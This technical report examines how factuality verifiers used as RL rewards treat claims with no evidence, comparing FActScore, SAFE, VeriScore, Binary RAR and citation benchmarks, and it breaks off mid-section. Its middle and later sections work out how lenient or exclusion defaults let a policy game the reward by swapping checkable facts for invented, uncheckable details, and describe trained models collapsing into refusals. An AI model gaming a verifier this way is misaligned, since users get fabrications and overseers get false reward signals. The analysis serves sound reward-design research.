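# Lenient verifier defaults and policies that learn to make uncheckable claims

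## How claim checking becomes a training reward

Developers first train a language model to imitate a large body of text, then adjust it to make its answers more useful or more accurate. Much of this adjustment uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes an answer, a program scores it, and the training program makes high-scoring answers more probable. Scoring is easy in mathematics and programming, because a program can compare a result with the known one or run the code. Biographies and answers about history can't be tested this way, so developers use a *verifier*, a program that splits an answer into separate factual claims and looks for evidence on each. The verifier finds no evidence on some claims, but the reward must still give them a value, and the value its designers choose becomes part of what the model is trained to maximize.

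### Policies, rewards and groups of answers

A *policy* is a rule that assigns a probability to each possible action in each situation. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) uses a thermostat as an example. The situation is the room's temperature, the actions are turning the heater on and off, and the *reward* is 1 when the room is within two degrees of the target and 0 otherwise. The thermostat starts by switching the heater at random. Over many trials, it takes the actions that earned reward more often, until it turns the heater on when the room is cold and off when the room is warm, though no one programmed that rule.

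For a language model, the situation is the prompt, the action is normally the whole answer, and the policy is the model itself. The reward is usually one number for the whole answer, however many sentences it has.

A widely used method for turning such numbers into training is Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced in work on mathematical reasoning. The older method it replaced, PPO, trains a second network, often about as large as the policy, to estimate how well an answer should be expected to score. GRPO does without that network. The policy writes several answers to the same prompt, and their average reward serves as the yardstick. Each answer then gets an *advantage*:

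advantage = (reward − group average) ÷ group standard deviation

Suppose four answers to one prompt receive rewards of 0.8, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.4. The average is 0.6 and the standard deviation is about 0.14. Each answer's advantage is its reward minus the average, divided by the standard deviation, which gives roughly +1.4, 0, 0 and −1.4. Training makes the first answer more probable and the last less probable, and the middle two have no effect. *DeepSeekMath* sampled 64 answers per question. Some later versions of the method skip the division and use only the difference from the average.

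Only differences in reward within a group affect training. *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026) points out that adding the same constant to every reward leaves the advantages unchanged. If all the answers in a group score the same, the model therefore learns nothing from them. In *What Broke & Why*, Verma (2026) describes a training run on a task far beyond the model's ability, in which every attempt scored zero for 156 steps. Verma concludes that reinforcement learning amplifies what a model already does some of the time, so it cannot reinforce a behaviour that never appears in the samples.

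Training also assigns credit coarsely. When the reward comes at the end of an answer, *DeepSeekMath* gives every token in that answer the same advantage. If an answer with four sound sentences and one dubious one scores above the group average, training reinforces all five. The effect of dubious sentences on the score can become visible only over many prompts, as they appear alongside better and worse sentences.

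Most recipes add a brake. The *KL penalty* takes its name from the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. It subtracts an amount that grows as the policy's probabilities move away from those of a reference model, usually the policy as it stood before this training. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) writes the resulting objective for factuality training as

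maximise: reward − β × KL(policy, reference model)

averaged over prompts and sampled answers. The number β sets the strength of the brake. A large β holds the policy near its starting point and a small one leaves it freer to chase reward; *DeepSeekMath* used 0.04. The penalty limits the damage from a badly designed reward without correcting the design. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) calls it a last-resort hedge for that reason, and notes that some recent large training runs have dropped it altogether.

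### From an answer to a score

In an invented example of how a verifier produces the reward, the prompt is "Who was Edda Marlow?" The policy's answer is that she was a Scottish engineer who designed the Carrow Point lighthouse, that construction began in 1908, that the lamp was first lit in 1911, and that she told her brother the tower stood on the wrong headland.

The verifier first extracts the claims, in this case five: her profession, the design, the two dates and the remark to her brother. Each claim has to make sense on its own, so the verifier replaces "she" with "Edda Marlow". Extraction prompts commonly exclude opinions and hypotheticals, because no evidence could establish them as fact.

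In the standard arrangement, which Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) call decompose-search-verify in *EAVer*, a program then looks for evidence on each claim separately, on the web or in a fixed collection such as Wikipedia. This takes many searches. The existing pipelines that Zheng and colleagues tested made between about 16 and 107 per answer.

A language model acting as judge then reads each claim beside the retrieved passages and returns a verdict. The instructions in *An Experimental Study of Hybrid Retrieval, NLI and Open-source LLMs* (2026) are typical. The judge may use only the supplied evidence, and it answers "Support" or "Contradict" if the passages clearly support or contradict the claim, and "Not Enough Evidence" otherwise. Some verifiers have only two labels, and some treat a claim as refuted if a thorough search finds no evidence for it. Suppose the search for Marlow finds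 a short entry in a register of engineers and an old newspaper report. Together they support the first three claims. The newspaper report gives 1913 as the year the lamp first shone, which contradicts the fourth claim, and neither source mentions a brother.

The last step turns the five verdicts into one number, usually based on *factual precision*, the number of supported claims divided by the number of claims scored. *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, a 2025 Meta paper by Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, introduces such a reward for GRPO. Its first term is F ÷ (T + 1), where F is the number of supported claims and T is the total; the added 1 prevents division by zero. With three of its five claims supported, the Marlow answer would get 3 ÷ 6, or 0.5, from this term.

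The reward has two more terms. Precision alone favours short answers, since one safe fact scores as well as fifty correct ones. The second term therefore grows with the logarithm of the number of supported claims. In an early experiment, Chen and colleagues asked the model who Leon Wildes was. It answered that Wildes was an immigration attorney, added that details of his work were not readily available, and then listed many correct facts about immigration law. The answer was detailed and highly precise, but it barely addressed the question. To discourage such answers, the third term adds a bonus when a language model rates the answer above one from a reference model.

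This kind of checking had been too slow for live training. VeriScore, the verifier Chen and colleagues started from, took about two minutes per answer. *DeepSeekMath* samples 64 answers per question, and checking that many one after another would take more than two hours. Chen and colleagues ran extraction, search and judgement in parallel, which cut the time to less than five seconds, fast enough to score answers during training.

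### Four ways to find nothing

The fifth claim, the remark to the brother, came back without evidence. At least four different histories could lie behind that result.

Marlow may or may not have made the remark on a walk that nobody wrote about, in which case no record can settle the claim. The remark may instead be in a letter in a private family archive, which a researcher with permission could read but a search engine cannot. It is also possible that a local history society has put the letter online and the search failed to return the page. Or the policy may have invented the remark because biographies often contain something similar.

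In all four cases the judge receives the same claim and the same few passages, none of which mentions a brother. Its verdict must be the same each time, because the cases differ only in facts about the world and the policy that the judge does not receive. It therefore cannot distinguish an honest report of an inaccessible letter from a fluent invention. Both are *uncheckable claims*, which this report defines as factual claims, true or false, on which the verifier in use finds no evidence either way.

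The label depends on the verifier as much as on the claim. In *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) traced the evidence for test claims from the collection to the final verdict. One collection, a complete Wikipedia snapshot of 5.4 million pages, held the full annotated evidence for all 66 FEVER benchmark claims that had any, but their standard search retrieved the full set for only 54. For real-world claims from a second benchmark, AVeriTeC, some evidence was missing before the search began. Human annotators had cited web pages for 99 of these claims, but the archived collection contained every cited page for only 39. For the other 60, the verifier had no access to part of the evidence, although the pages had evidently existed.

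A system can also retrieve the evidence it needs and still return "not enough information". Pavlíček and colleagues ran a second test on small collections made up of the annotated evidence, where almost any search succeeds. Their system returned "not enough information" on 34 claims that the annotators had marked as supported or refuted. The judge had the complete evidence for 33 of them. It abstained on 15 of those, and an automatic consistency check overrode its verdict on the other 18. One claim was that Labor Day is incapable of honouring workers' contributions. The judge correctly wrote that the evidence refuted this but entered "supported" in the verdict field, so the consistency check replaced the contradictory reply with "not enough information".

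The system also made the opposite mistake. Annotators had marked 65 of the Wikipedia claims as lacking evidence. When the system could search the full snapshot, it found pages on related subjects and judged only 14 of these claims correctly. In nearly all the other cases, it declared the claim supported or refuted. These experiments used one fairly small judge model, so the rates may not carry over to stronger ones, but the results are reason enough not to treat "not enough evidence" as a property of the claim.

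### An uncheckable claim may be true

In *LLMpedia*, Saeed and Razniewski (2026) had gpt-5-mini write roughly a million encyclopedia articles from memory and checked a random sample against Wikipedia. For subjects that Wikipedia covers, the evidence supported 68.4% of the claims, refuted 1.2%, and left 30.5% undecided. The undecided share rose from 4% to 43% as the articles moved from well-known subjects to obscure ones, while the refuted share never exceeded 2%.

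Saeed and Razniewski conclude that the model does not state more falsehoods about obscure subjects, and that there is just less evidence to check its claims against. They have some support for this. For subjects with no Wikipedia article, they searched 133 other reputable websites, and where they found usable material, it supported 57.6% of the claims. A verifier limited to Wikipedia would have found no evidence on any of these claims, so many uncheckable claims are true and need only a better search.

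The low refutation rate is weaker evidence than it looks, though, because Wikipedia can refute a claim only if it covers the point. An invented detail about a minor figure would usually be left undecided, along with true details that Wikipedia doesn't cover. It is unknown how many of the undecided claims are false. A training reward will therefore reward some invented claims if it treats all undecided claims as true, or penalize some correct ones if it treats them all as false.

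### What the reward does with an empty search

A reward's *default* is the value it gives to a claim without evidence. The Marlow answer has three supported claims, one contradicted claim and one with no evidence, so its factual precision depends on the default.

| Default | Treatment of a claim without evidence | Score of the Marlow answer |
|---|---|---|
| Lenient | Counts as supported, or at least carries no penalty | 4 ÷ 5 = 0.80 |
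| Strict | Scores the same as an unsupported or false claim | 3 ÷ 5 = 0.60 |
| Exclusion | Drops out of the score altogether | 3 ÷ 4 = 0.75 |

The gap can be much wider on real data. Saeed and Razniewski checked gpt-5-mini articles against Wikipedia, and the articles score 97.1% when undecided claims are excluded. The same articles score 68.4% under a strict default and would score about 99% under a lenient one.

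In an evaluation, the default verdict for uncheckable claims affects only the published score, but in training it can change the model. GRPO compares answers to the same prompt, so the default has no effect when every answer has the same mix of verdicts. If one answer includes an uncheckable claim, such as a remark to a brother, and another leaves it out, the default can determine which one scores above the group's average. Such differences should be common, because nearly a third of gpt-5-mini's claims could not be confirmed or refuted using Wikipedia, even on subjects Wikipedia covers. The question is what a policy learns over thousands of these comparisons from a lenient default, a strict default, or the exclusion of uncheckable claims.

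## What verifiers do when they find no evidence

FActScore, SAFE and VeriScore, widely used scores for the factuality of long answers, credit a claim only if the evidence supports it. If the search finds nothing, any claim that reaches a verdict counts against the answer. More lenient rules appear in a newer reward designed for training, in one benchmark's instructions for judging research reports, and in the code that handles extraction and errors.

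### Credit only for support

*FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) set the pattern with biographies written by language models. It scores each biography by its factual precision, the share of its facts that Wikipedia supports, and averages these scores over the answers in which the model did not decline to respond. *FActScore* tests whether Wikipedia supports a fact rather than whether the fact is true, because sources can conflict and readers differ in which ones they trust. A fact that Wikipedia leaves out therefore counts as not supported.

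To see what this verdict covers, they examined 30 facts from Perplexity AI, a search engine built on a language model, that annotators had marked as not supported. A particular sentence in Wikipedia contradicted 13 of them. The page as a whole was evidence against another seven, often because it lacked something it should have contained if the fact were true. For example, Perplexity AI said that Julia Faye appeared in the 1934 film *Cleopatra*, but neither the page on Faye nor the page on the film mentions the other. A missing mention is fairly good evidence against a film credit, but much weaker evidence against another claim in the same group, that the actor Kang Ji-hwan had given money to charities. Three more were annotation errors, typically because the information was missing from the subject's own page. For example, Zamfir Arbore did work for the newspaper *Românul*, but Wikipedia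 mentions this only on the newspaper's page.

SAFE (Wei and colleagues, 2024) extends the method to other topics and searches Google instead of Wikipedia. It also uses a language model as a relevance filter to decide which claims are worth checking. Claims that pass are labeled "supported" or "not supported", and the others appear to drop out of the score. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) ran SAFE on answers that averaged 46.00 claims, with 30.54 supported and 14.71 not supported. The reported precision of 0.675 equals 30.54 ÷ (30.54 + 14.71), so the remaining 0.75 claims per answer seem to have had no effect. SAFE thus applies a strict default to the claims it searches for and excludes the ones it filters out. The filter removed few claims here, but Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024) found in *VERISCORE* that it also discards claims that a search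 could have settled.

Song and colleagues' verifier, VeriScore, starts from three verdicts: supported, contradicted and inconclusive. Human annotators compared 320 claims with their search results and marked 176 as supported, 9 as contradicted and 135 as inconclusive. Because contradictions were rare, Song and colleagues merged the last two groups into "unsupported". For 128 of the 144 claims in the merged group, the evidence left some part of the claim unsettled. A low VeriScore therefore mostly reflects missing evidence, and the evidence is thin because the judge receives only the titles, snippets and links of up to ten Google results. The rule was still in use in 2026, when *Only Say What You Know* adopted VeriScore as its main measure, with GPT-5 as the underlying model.

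### A reward that only a contradiction can lose

Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, designed a reward with the opposite default. (This is a different team from the one at Meta that built a training reward on VeriScore.) They call it Binary RAR, short for binary retrieval-augmented reward. For a prompt x, an answer y and the retrieved documents C(x, y), it is

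r(x, y) = 1 if no contradictions are found between (x, y) and C(x, y)

r(x, y) = 0 otherwise

The verifier checks the whole answer, rather than individual claims, for conflicts with eight retrieved passages. Its prompt specifies a score of 1 if the passages fully support the answer, and also if the answer adds information that they neither contain nor contradict. Under this contradiction-only reward, an answer can include any number of uncheckable claims without penalty, even though a single wrong date forfeits the entire reward.

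The paper's definition of a correct answer is stricter, requiring evidence for all the information in the answer. The reward is a proxy for that standard, and a false claim can satisfy the proxy if no retrieved passage covers the point.

Chen, Asai and colleagues limited how often the documents would lack relevant evidence. Before training, they collected up to ten web pages for each prompt and discarded prompts with fewer than three, so questions about people with almost no presence on the web rarely entered training. But the filter applies only to prompts, so an answer about a well-documented person can still contain an invented private remark.

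### Why designers choose leniency

The main argument for leniency is that a search can miss the evidence for a true claim. Pavlíček and colleagues found that their search failed to retrieve evidence that was in the collection. Amatya and colleagues measured the effect on VeriScore. Two of them independently labelled 300 claims without seeing VeriScore's verdicts. Where the two agreed, VeriScore was correct on 97% of the claims it had accepted but only 65% of those it had rejected.

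The results also depend heavily on where the verifier looks for evidence. When Amatya and colleagues checked biography claims against the subject's Wikipedia article instead of the web, precision fell by about twenty points for the models that gave long answers. Passages from the article supported only two fifths of the claims that the web search had supported. *FactAlign* (2024), which trains models with SAFE's counts, replaced Google with a Wikipedia search to save money. Its counts of supported claims correlated with SAFE's at 0.93, but its counts of unsupported claims correlated at only 0.82.

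In training, each time the verifier mistakenly rejects a true claim, it lowers the reward of the answer containing that claim. Suppose two answers each make four true claims, and the search finds evidence for all four in the first answer but only three in the second. A strict rule scores them 1.00 and 0.75, and GRPO makes the second answer less probable because the search failed. A contradiction-only rule gives both answers the same score, so the failed search doesn't affect training.

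Chen, Asai and colleagues give a version of this argument for a variant of VeriScore that rewards the share of claims the evidence does not contradict. They point out that if every retrieved document is irrelevant, all answers receive the same reward, which removes noise. That case doesn't favour leniency, because an accurate strict verifier would also give all answers the same score, zero. Leniency helps when the search succeeds on some claims and fails on others, as in the example above. It has the same effect if the fourth claim in the second answer is invented.

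### Cited pages that will not open

Citation checkers start from a link the model supplied, so they also have to handle pages that do not open.

*Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) scores links and facts separately. "Link Works" is 1 if the address returns readable content and 0 if the page is missing, denies access, blocks the checker or times out. "Fact Check" is 1 if the page supports the claim or is consistent with it, and 0 if the page contradicts the claim, does not contain it or leaves the judge uncertain. Both defaults are strict, and the separate scores show a developer whether the link or the fact was at fault. However, a real journal article behind a paywall gets the same zero for its link as an invented address. The evaluation program retries failed requests up to five times, which helps with brief outages but not with paywalls.

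*ResearcherBench* (2025) uses a simpler rule that scores a claim 1 if the text extracted from the cited page supports it and 0 otherwise. *DeepResearch Bench* (2025) describes a similar rule. Its citation test, FACT, downloads each cited page with a tool called Jina Reader, and a judge returns "support" or "not support". Neither verdict covers a page that the tool cannot open.

*How Far Are We from Genuinely Useful Deep Research Agents?* (2025) investigated missing FACT results. Some were missing because the cited pages belonged to academic publishers, government agencies and companies whose websites block automated readers. Others were missing because the models had made up the addresses. The paper describes the blocked pages as "missing citations", which suggests that the calculation excludes them instead of counting them as unsupported. If it also excludes fabricated addresses, a made-up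 link does not lower a model's citation accuracy. The link would still add nothing to the benchmark's other measure, the number of supported citations per task.

Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) openly chose a lenient default in *CompareDR*, a benchmark that rates whole research reports. A language model checks selected claims that could affect the rating. It can return the verdict "insufficient material", and it is told that "Failed acquisition is not contradiction." A judge first rates the report from 1 to 5 on each criterion, then reconsiders after the checks. If a check settles nothing, the judge must keep the earlier rating. The default is therefore the judge's opinion of the claim before the check, which favours claims that sound plausible.

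The judge did not always follow these instructions. In an audit, Wu and colleagues found that it had sometimes lowered scores because a source was inaccessible. A verifier may therefore apply a different default from the one in its prompt.

### Leniency outside the verdict

Even with a strict verdict, other parts of the program can let uncheckable claims through. The first is extraction, because a claim that the extractor skips is never scored. When human raters compared VeriScore's lists of claims with SAFE's, they complained that SAFE included personal experiences such as "My grandpa assembled a TV." Leaving such sentences out is reasonable in an evaluation, but in a training reward it lets the policy add them without penalty. Extraction also varies between runs. When Amatya and colleagues ran VeriScore twice on the same answers, the two lists of claims were identical for fewer than half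 of the answers.

Citation checkers have a similar gap. *DeepResearch Bench* extracts pairs of statements and URLs, so a statement with no link does not count toward its accuracy score. *ResearcherBench* partly closes the gap by also scoring how much of the report has citations.

The judge can be lenient even when the scoring formula is strict. In the automated version of FActScore, a language model decides whether each fact is true or false, usually with passages from Wikipedia. Min and colleagues also tested it without the passages. Human annotators scored biographies by InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, at 42.5%. ChatGPT scored them at 47.6% with the passages and 82.1% from memory. The default was strict in both tests, but without the passages ChatGPT accepted many facts that Wikipedia did not support. A verifier whose search has failed could make the same mistake unless its judge has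 a clear way to report that it found no evidence.

When an answer contains no claims, its precision is zero divided by zero, and VeriScore's formula sets the score to zero. This convention alone can change a result substantially. In Amatya and colleagues' comparison, a model that usually gave one-word answers had a precision of 0.101 on one set of prompts, and 0.781 when they excluded the answers without claims.

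Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) offer two versions of a truthfulness reward in *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*. The first averages the scores of all claims and gives 0 if there are none. The second scores only claims missing from a checklist of verified facts, and gives 1 if there are no such claims. An answer with no claims therefore gets the lowest possible value from the first version and the highest from the second.

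Li and colleagues' method also shows how excluding claims that lack evidence can move the default elsewhere instead of removing it. Before policy training, a verifier checks claims sampled from the base model against Wikipedia and labels each as supported, refuted or lacking enough information. They discard the last group and train a small reward model on the other two. During policy training, this reward model scores every claim from 0 to 1 without any search. Some of these claims will resemble the discarded ones, and since the reward model has no labelled examples of that kind, its guess becomes the default.

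Searches that fail for technical reasons also have to be assigned a reward. Under Binary RAR's equation, an empty set of documents contains no contradictions, so a crashed search would earn the full reward unless the surrounding code caught the error. Storing the documents in advance makes this less likely. Under a strict precision score, the same crash would earn zero, and either value could enter training without anyone having chosen it.

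Amatya and colleagues found a bug of this sort in the code of KnowRL, another method for training factual models. Before sending text to the fact checker, the code removed the tag that marks the start of the model's reasoning. This cut the average number of extracted facts from 11.8 to 5.3 and left two fifths of the responses with none. Repairing the tag restored the missing facts, but readers could not have detected the loss from the published reward formula.

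### Training a verifier to report missing evidence

Developers can also train the verifier itself, in which case "not enough information" needs a reward of its own. In Veri-R1, by He, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Veri-R1*, a model receives a claim, searches up to three times and returns a label with a list of evidence. The label is "support", "refute" or "not enough info". GRPO then trains the model with

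reward = label reward × validity weight + evidence reward + format reward

The label reward is 2 for the correct label and 0 otherwise. The evidence reward ranges from 0 to 1 and measures the overlap between the passages the model cites and the *gold evidence*, the passages that human annotators identified. A correctly formatted response earns an additional 1.

The validity weight is meant to stop lucky guesses from earning reward. When the correct label is "support" or "refute", the weight is 1 if the model cites all the gold evidence, 0.5 if it cites more than half, and 0 otherwise. A model that cites two of a claim's four gold passages therefore gets no label reward, even if its label is right. When the correct label is "not enough info", the weight is always 1. He and colleagues explain that such claims often have no explicit evidence to find.

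The exemption is hard to avoid, but it affects which label the model should choose after a poor search. Suppose the model has found half the gold evidence or less. If the claim is supported or refuted, no label earns any label reward. If the evidence really is insufficient, "not enough info" earns 2. That label therefore never earns less label reward than the others and sometimes earns more, whether the search was thorough or careless. The evidence reward creates an opposing incentive, because the model earns it by finding the gold passages.

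Before training, the larger models tended to make the opposite mistake. The 7- and 8-billion-parameter versions recognised missing evidence less often than the 3-billion-parameter ones, and one of them often labelled claims with insufficient evidence "refute". Training raised the smaller Qwen model's accuracy on these claims from 42% to 67% on one benchmark and from 64% to 90% on another, counting both the label and the cited evidence. The smaller Llama model improved on some benchmarks but fell from 36% to 32% on a third benchmark. If a verifier like this supplied the reward for another model, the default would matter more as the verifier got better at recognising missing evidence, because the default would apply to more claims.

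### One answer under each rule

Suppose a longer answer about Edda Marlow, the invented lighthouse engineer, makes ten claims, each with a citation. The evidence supports six and contradicts one, the year the lamp was first lit. The verifier finds no evidence for the other three: Marlow's remark to her brother, her cousin's trade, and a detail whose cited page blocks automated readers.

The table gives the answer's score as written and after someone corrects the year. The scores are based on four assumptions: the cited pages and the search results agree, SAFE's filter removes the cousin's trade, VeriScore extracts all ten claims, and FACT drops the blocked page. For SAFE and VeriScore, the table shows only precision. Their full score, F1@K, also rewards an answer for having more supported claims, as *HalluLens* (2025) explains for SAFE. CompareDR is absent because it rates whole reports.

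| Rule | Effect of the three claims without evidence | As written | Year corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore | All count against the answer | 6 ÷ 10 = 0.60 | 7 ÷ 10 = 0.70 |
| VeriScore | All count against the answer | 6 ÷ 10 = 0.60 | 7 ÷ 10 = 0.70 |
| SAFE | The cousin's trade drops out; two count against | 6 ÷ 9 = 0.67 | 7 ÷ 9 = 0.78 |
| Fact Check | All count against the answer | 6 ÷ 10 = 0.60 | 7 ÷ 10 = 0.70 |
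| Link Works | Only the blocked page counts against | 9 ÷ 10 = 0.90 | 9 ÷ 10 = 0.90 |
| FACT citation accuracy | The blocked page drops out; two count against | 6 ÷ 9 = 0.67 | 7 ÷ 9 = 0.78 |
| Full exclusion | All drop out | 6 ÷ 7 = 0.86 | 7 ÷ 7 = 1.00 |
| Share of claims not contradicted | All count in the answer's favour | 9 ÷ 10 = 0.90 | 10 ÷ 10 = 1.00 |
| Binary RAR | None | 0 | 1 |

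## When an uncheckable claim pays better than a checkable one

Suppose the policy has room for one more claim about Edda Marlow, the invented lighthouse engineer. It could give her year of birth, which a register of engineers records, or say that she disliked the colour of the lantern room, which no source mentions. Training favours whichever kind of claim gets the higher average reward. The average for birth years depends on how often the policy gets such facts right and how heavily mistakes are penalised, while the lantern room claim gets whatever reward the verifier gives by default to claims it can't check.

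### The break-even probability

The simplest reward gives each claim its own points and adds them up. A supported claim earns 1, a contradicted claim costs c, and a claim without evidence earns the default, d. Assume for now that the verifier always finds the evidence on birth years, and that the policy gets them right with probability p. A birth year then earns, on average,

p − (1 − p)c

The remark about the lantern room earns d whether or not it is true. It pays better when d is greater than p − (1 − p)c, which rearranges to

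p < (d + c) ÷ (1 + c)

The right-hand side is the break-even probability. If the policy is right about birth years less often than that, the uncheckable remark earns more.

| Cost of a contradicted claim | d = 1 | d = 0 | d = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| c = 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0 |
| c = 3 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| c = 9 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.80 |

When missing evidence counts as support (d = 1), a checkable claim can at best tie with an uncheckable one, and only if the policy is never wrong. When missing evidence scores zero (d = 0) and a contradicted claim loses one point, the policy should state the birth year if it is more than 50% likely to be right. The break-even probability reaches zero only under the strict default, where missing evidence is penalized as much as a contradiction (d = −c). Deducting one point for missing evidence is therefore strict if a contradiction also loses one point. With the same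 deduction but a nine-point penalty for a contradiction, the uncheckable remark still has a higher expected score than a birth year with a 75% chance of being right.

In the d = 0 column, the uncheckable claim becomes more attractive as the penalty for mistakes rises. This is a problem because heavier penalties are a standard proposal for reducing invented facts. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) suggests telling the model that a correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a mistake loses t ÷ (1 − t). Answering then raises the expected score only when the model's confidence is above t. For t = 0.9 the penalty is 9, and the formula above gives the same threshold when c = 9 and d = 0. The penalty is meant to make an unsure model say "I don't know", but if a claim without evidence also earns 0, the model can avoid the penalty just as well by writing something that no one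 can check.

*Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026) compares b, the reward for an unverifiable verdict, with pr, the average reward for a verdict that a checker must accept. The paper traces this kind of comparison to a 1970 rule by Chow for deciding when to answer and when to abstain.

Models do learn to collect safe rewards of this kind during training, at least by refusing to answer. KnowRL, one of the factuality methods that Amatya and colleagues reproduced, gives a reward of 2 for a correct answer, 1 for declining and −1 for a wrong answer. Declining therefore has the higher expected reward for a model that is right less than two thirds of the time. In the reproduction, every run that used the published code's learning rate, or skipped a preliminary round of supervised training, collapsed into refusals. A run with the preliminary round and a different learning rate did not,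 so the rewards alone did not determine the outcome.

Real verifiers also miss evidence on checkable claims. Let s be the chance that the verifier confirms a true birth year, and k the chance that it contradicts a false one. In all other cases the birth year earns d, like the remark. The break-even point is then easiest to write as odds:

p ÷ (1 − p) = (k ÷ s) × (c + d) ÷ (1 − d)

Contradictions can be rare, as Song and colleagues' annotators found. If s is 0.8 and k is 0.2, with c = 1 and d = 0, the break-even probability falls from 0.5 to 0.2. A verifier that seldom catches errors therefore weakens the incentive to avoid checkable facts, but only because false birth years now usually get the default too.

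### Adding claims and replacing them

Most factuality rewards use a share of claims instead of a sum, so the value of one claim depends on the others in the answer. For example, an answer with seven supported and three contradicted claims has a factual precision of 0.70. The policy could add ten uncheckable claims, replace the three contradicted claims with uncheckable ones, or delete the contradicted claims.

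| Change to the answer | Counted as supported | Excluded | Counted as unsupported |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7 ÷ 10 = 0.70 | 7 ÷ 10 = 0.70 | 7 ÷ 10 = 0.70 |
| Add ten uncheckable claims | 17 ÷ 20 = 0.85 | 7 ÷ 10 = 0.70 | 7 ÷ 20 = 0.35 |
| Replace the three false claims with uncheckable ones | 10 ÷ 10 = 1.00 | 7 ÷ 7 = 1.00 | 7 ÷ 10 = 0.70 |
| Delete the three false claims | 7 ÷ 7 = 1.00 | 7 ÷ 7 = 1.00 | 7 ÷ 7 = 1.00 |

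Excluding uncheckable claims from the score is neutral when a policy adds them, but when they replace false claims, it is as generous as counting them as supported. A policy that replaces a wrong date with an unrecorded remark moves from 0.70 towards a perfect score under both rules. Under the strict rule, this replacement doesn't improve the score, but deleting the date does.

Under exclusion, the break-even probability for a checkable claim is the answer's current precision. Adding a birth year that has a 60% chance of being right lowers the expected precision from 0.70 to 7.6 ÷ 11, or 0.69, while adding the lantern-room remark leaves it at 0.70. The break-even probability rises as the policy removes its errors. Once every remaining claim has support, adding any checkable claim that might be wrong lowers the expected score, while adding an uncheckable one doesn't change it.

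The replacement row assumes that the policy knows which three claims are false. If it replaced three of the ten at random, the expected precision under exclusion would stay at 0.70, because the policy would remove true and false claims in proportion. Counting uncheckable claims as supported would still raise the expected score to 0.79. Exclusion therefore rewards replacement only if the policy can identify its weaker claims better than chance.

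There is good evidence that trained models can do this. When Chen, Asai and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model with Binary RAR, the average number of claims in its biographies fell from 30.0 to 13.6, while the number of correct claims fell only from 8.8 to 8.6. Nearly everything the model stopped writing was wrong or lacked support. The model cut these claims rather than replacing them, but a policy that can tell which claims to cut has the information it needs to replace them instead if that earns more reward.

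### When one contradiction loses everything

Under Binary RAR, a single contradiction reduces the reward from 1 to 0. Suppose an answer makes ten checkable claims, each with an independent 95% chance of being right, and the verifier catches every error. The answer passes with probability 0.95^10, or about 60%. With five such claims, it passes about 77% of the time.

The policy can fill the other five places with uncheckable claims and still pass 77% of the time. Each checkable claim multiplies the chance of passing by its own chance of being right, while an uncheckable claim leaves the chance of passing unchanged. The break-even probability is therefore 1, as it was for d = 1 in the simple sum.

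Making fewer checkable claims raises the expected reward proportionally more on subjects the model knows less well. At 80% accuracy per claim, ten checkable claims all pass about 11% of the time and five all pass about 33% of the time, so halving the number triples the expected reward. At 95% accuracy, halving it raises the expected reward by less than a third.

An all-or-nothing reward can also be strict. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*, also score an answer's accuracy as 1 or 0, but the answer earns the 1 only if the reference documents support every claim. They instruct the judge to mark a sentence "unsupported" unless it finds a clear supporting excerpt, so one uncheckable claim fails the answer just as one false claim does. An answer with five checkable claims still passes more often than one with ten,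 so both this design and the contradiction-only one favour shorter answers. Only the contradiction-only design lets the policy replace the checkable claims it drops with uncheckable ones.

### Silence pays the same

In the 77% example, stopping after five claims earned the same reward as adding five uncheckable ones. Binary RAR also gives a reward of 1 to "I don't know", because that answer contradicts nothing. The reward therefore discourages doubtful checkable claims, but it doesn't encourage the policy to replace them with invented details.

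Several features of training can break this tie. One is the policy's starting habits. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, work from a known result about training with a KL penalty. The best possible policy gives each answer y a probability proportional to

(probability of y under the reference model) × exp(reward of y ÷ β)

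where β is the strength of the penalty. If two answers earn the same reward, the exponential factor is the same for both, and their relative odds stay where they were before training.

Uncheckable claims can become more common even when they get the same reward as saying nothing. Suppose the reference model, asked about the Carrow Point lamp, gives a wrong year in 60% of its answers, leaves the year out in 30%, and offers an unrecorded remark instead in 10%. A contradiction-only reward gives these answers 0, 1 and 1 respectively. With a small β, answers with a wrong year almost disappear, while the other two kinds keep their ratio of three to one. Answers that leave the year out therefore rise from 30% to about 75%, and answers with the unrecorded remark rise from 10% to about 25%.

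The original form of GRPO can favour saying less because it divides each answer's contribution to the update by the answer's length. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) shows that, as a result, short answers with a positive advantage get larger updates per token than long ones. If a 100-token answer and a 200-token answer have the same positive advantage, each token in the shorter answer gets twice the weight. Chen, Asai and colleagues used this form of GRPO, while the Meta team that built a reward on VeriScore used Dr. GRPO, a later variant that removes the division.

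Omitting a claim is also safer for accuracy, because a claim that looks uncheckable may turn out to conflict with a retrieved page.

In one of Chen, Asai and colleagues' experiments, the model learned to say less, although padding its answers with unrecorded detail would have earned the same reward. With β at 0.001, the penalty was too weak to stop the policy from drifting towards very short, uninformative answers. These lost more often on AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which a language model compares two answers to the same request. Raising β to 0.003 kept the answers informative.

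### How a bonus for detail tips the balance

Because accuracy rewards tend to shorten answers, designers often add a term that favours detail. Wang and colleagues use a language model to judge how detailed each answer is. They subtract 0.2 from the reward if the answer has no detail beyond the minimum, 0.1 if it has some extra information, and nothing if it is rich in detail.

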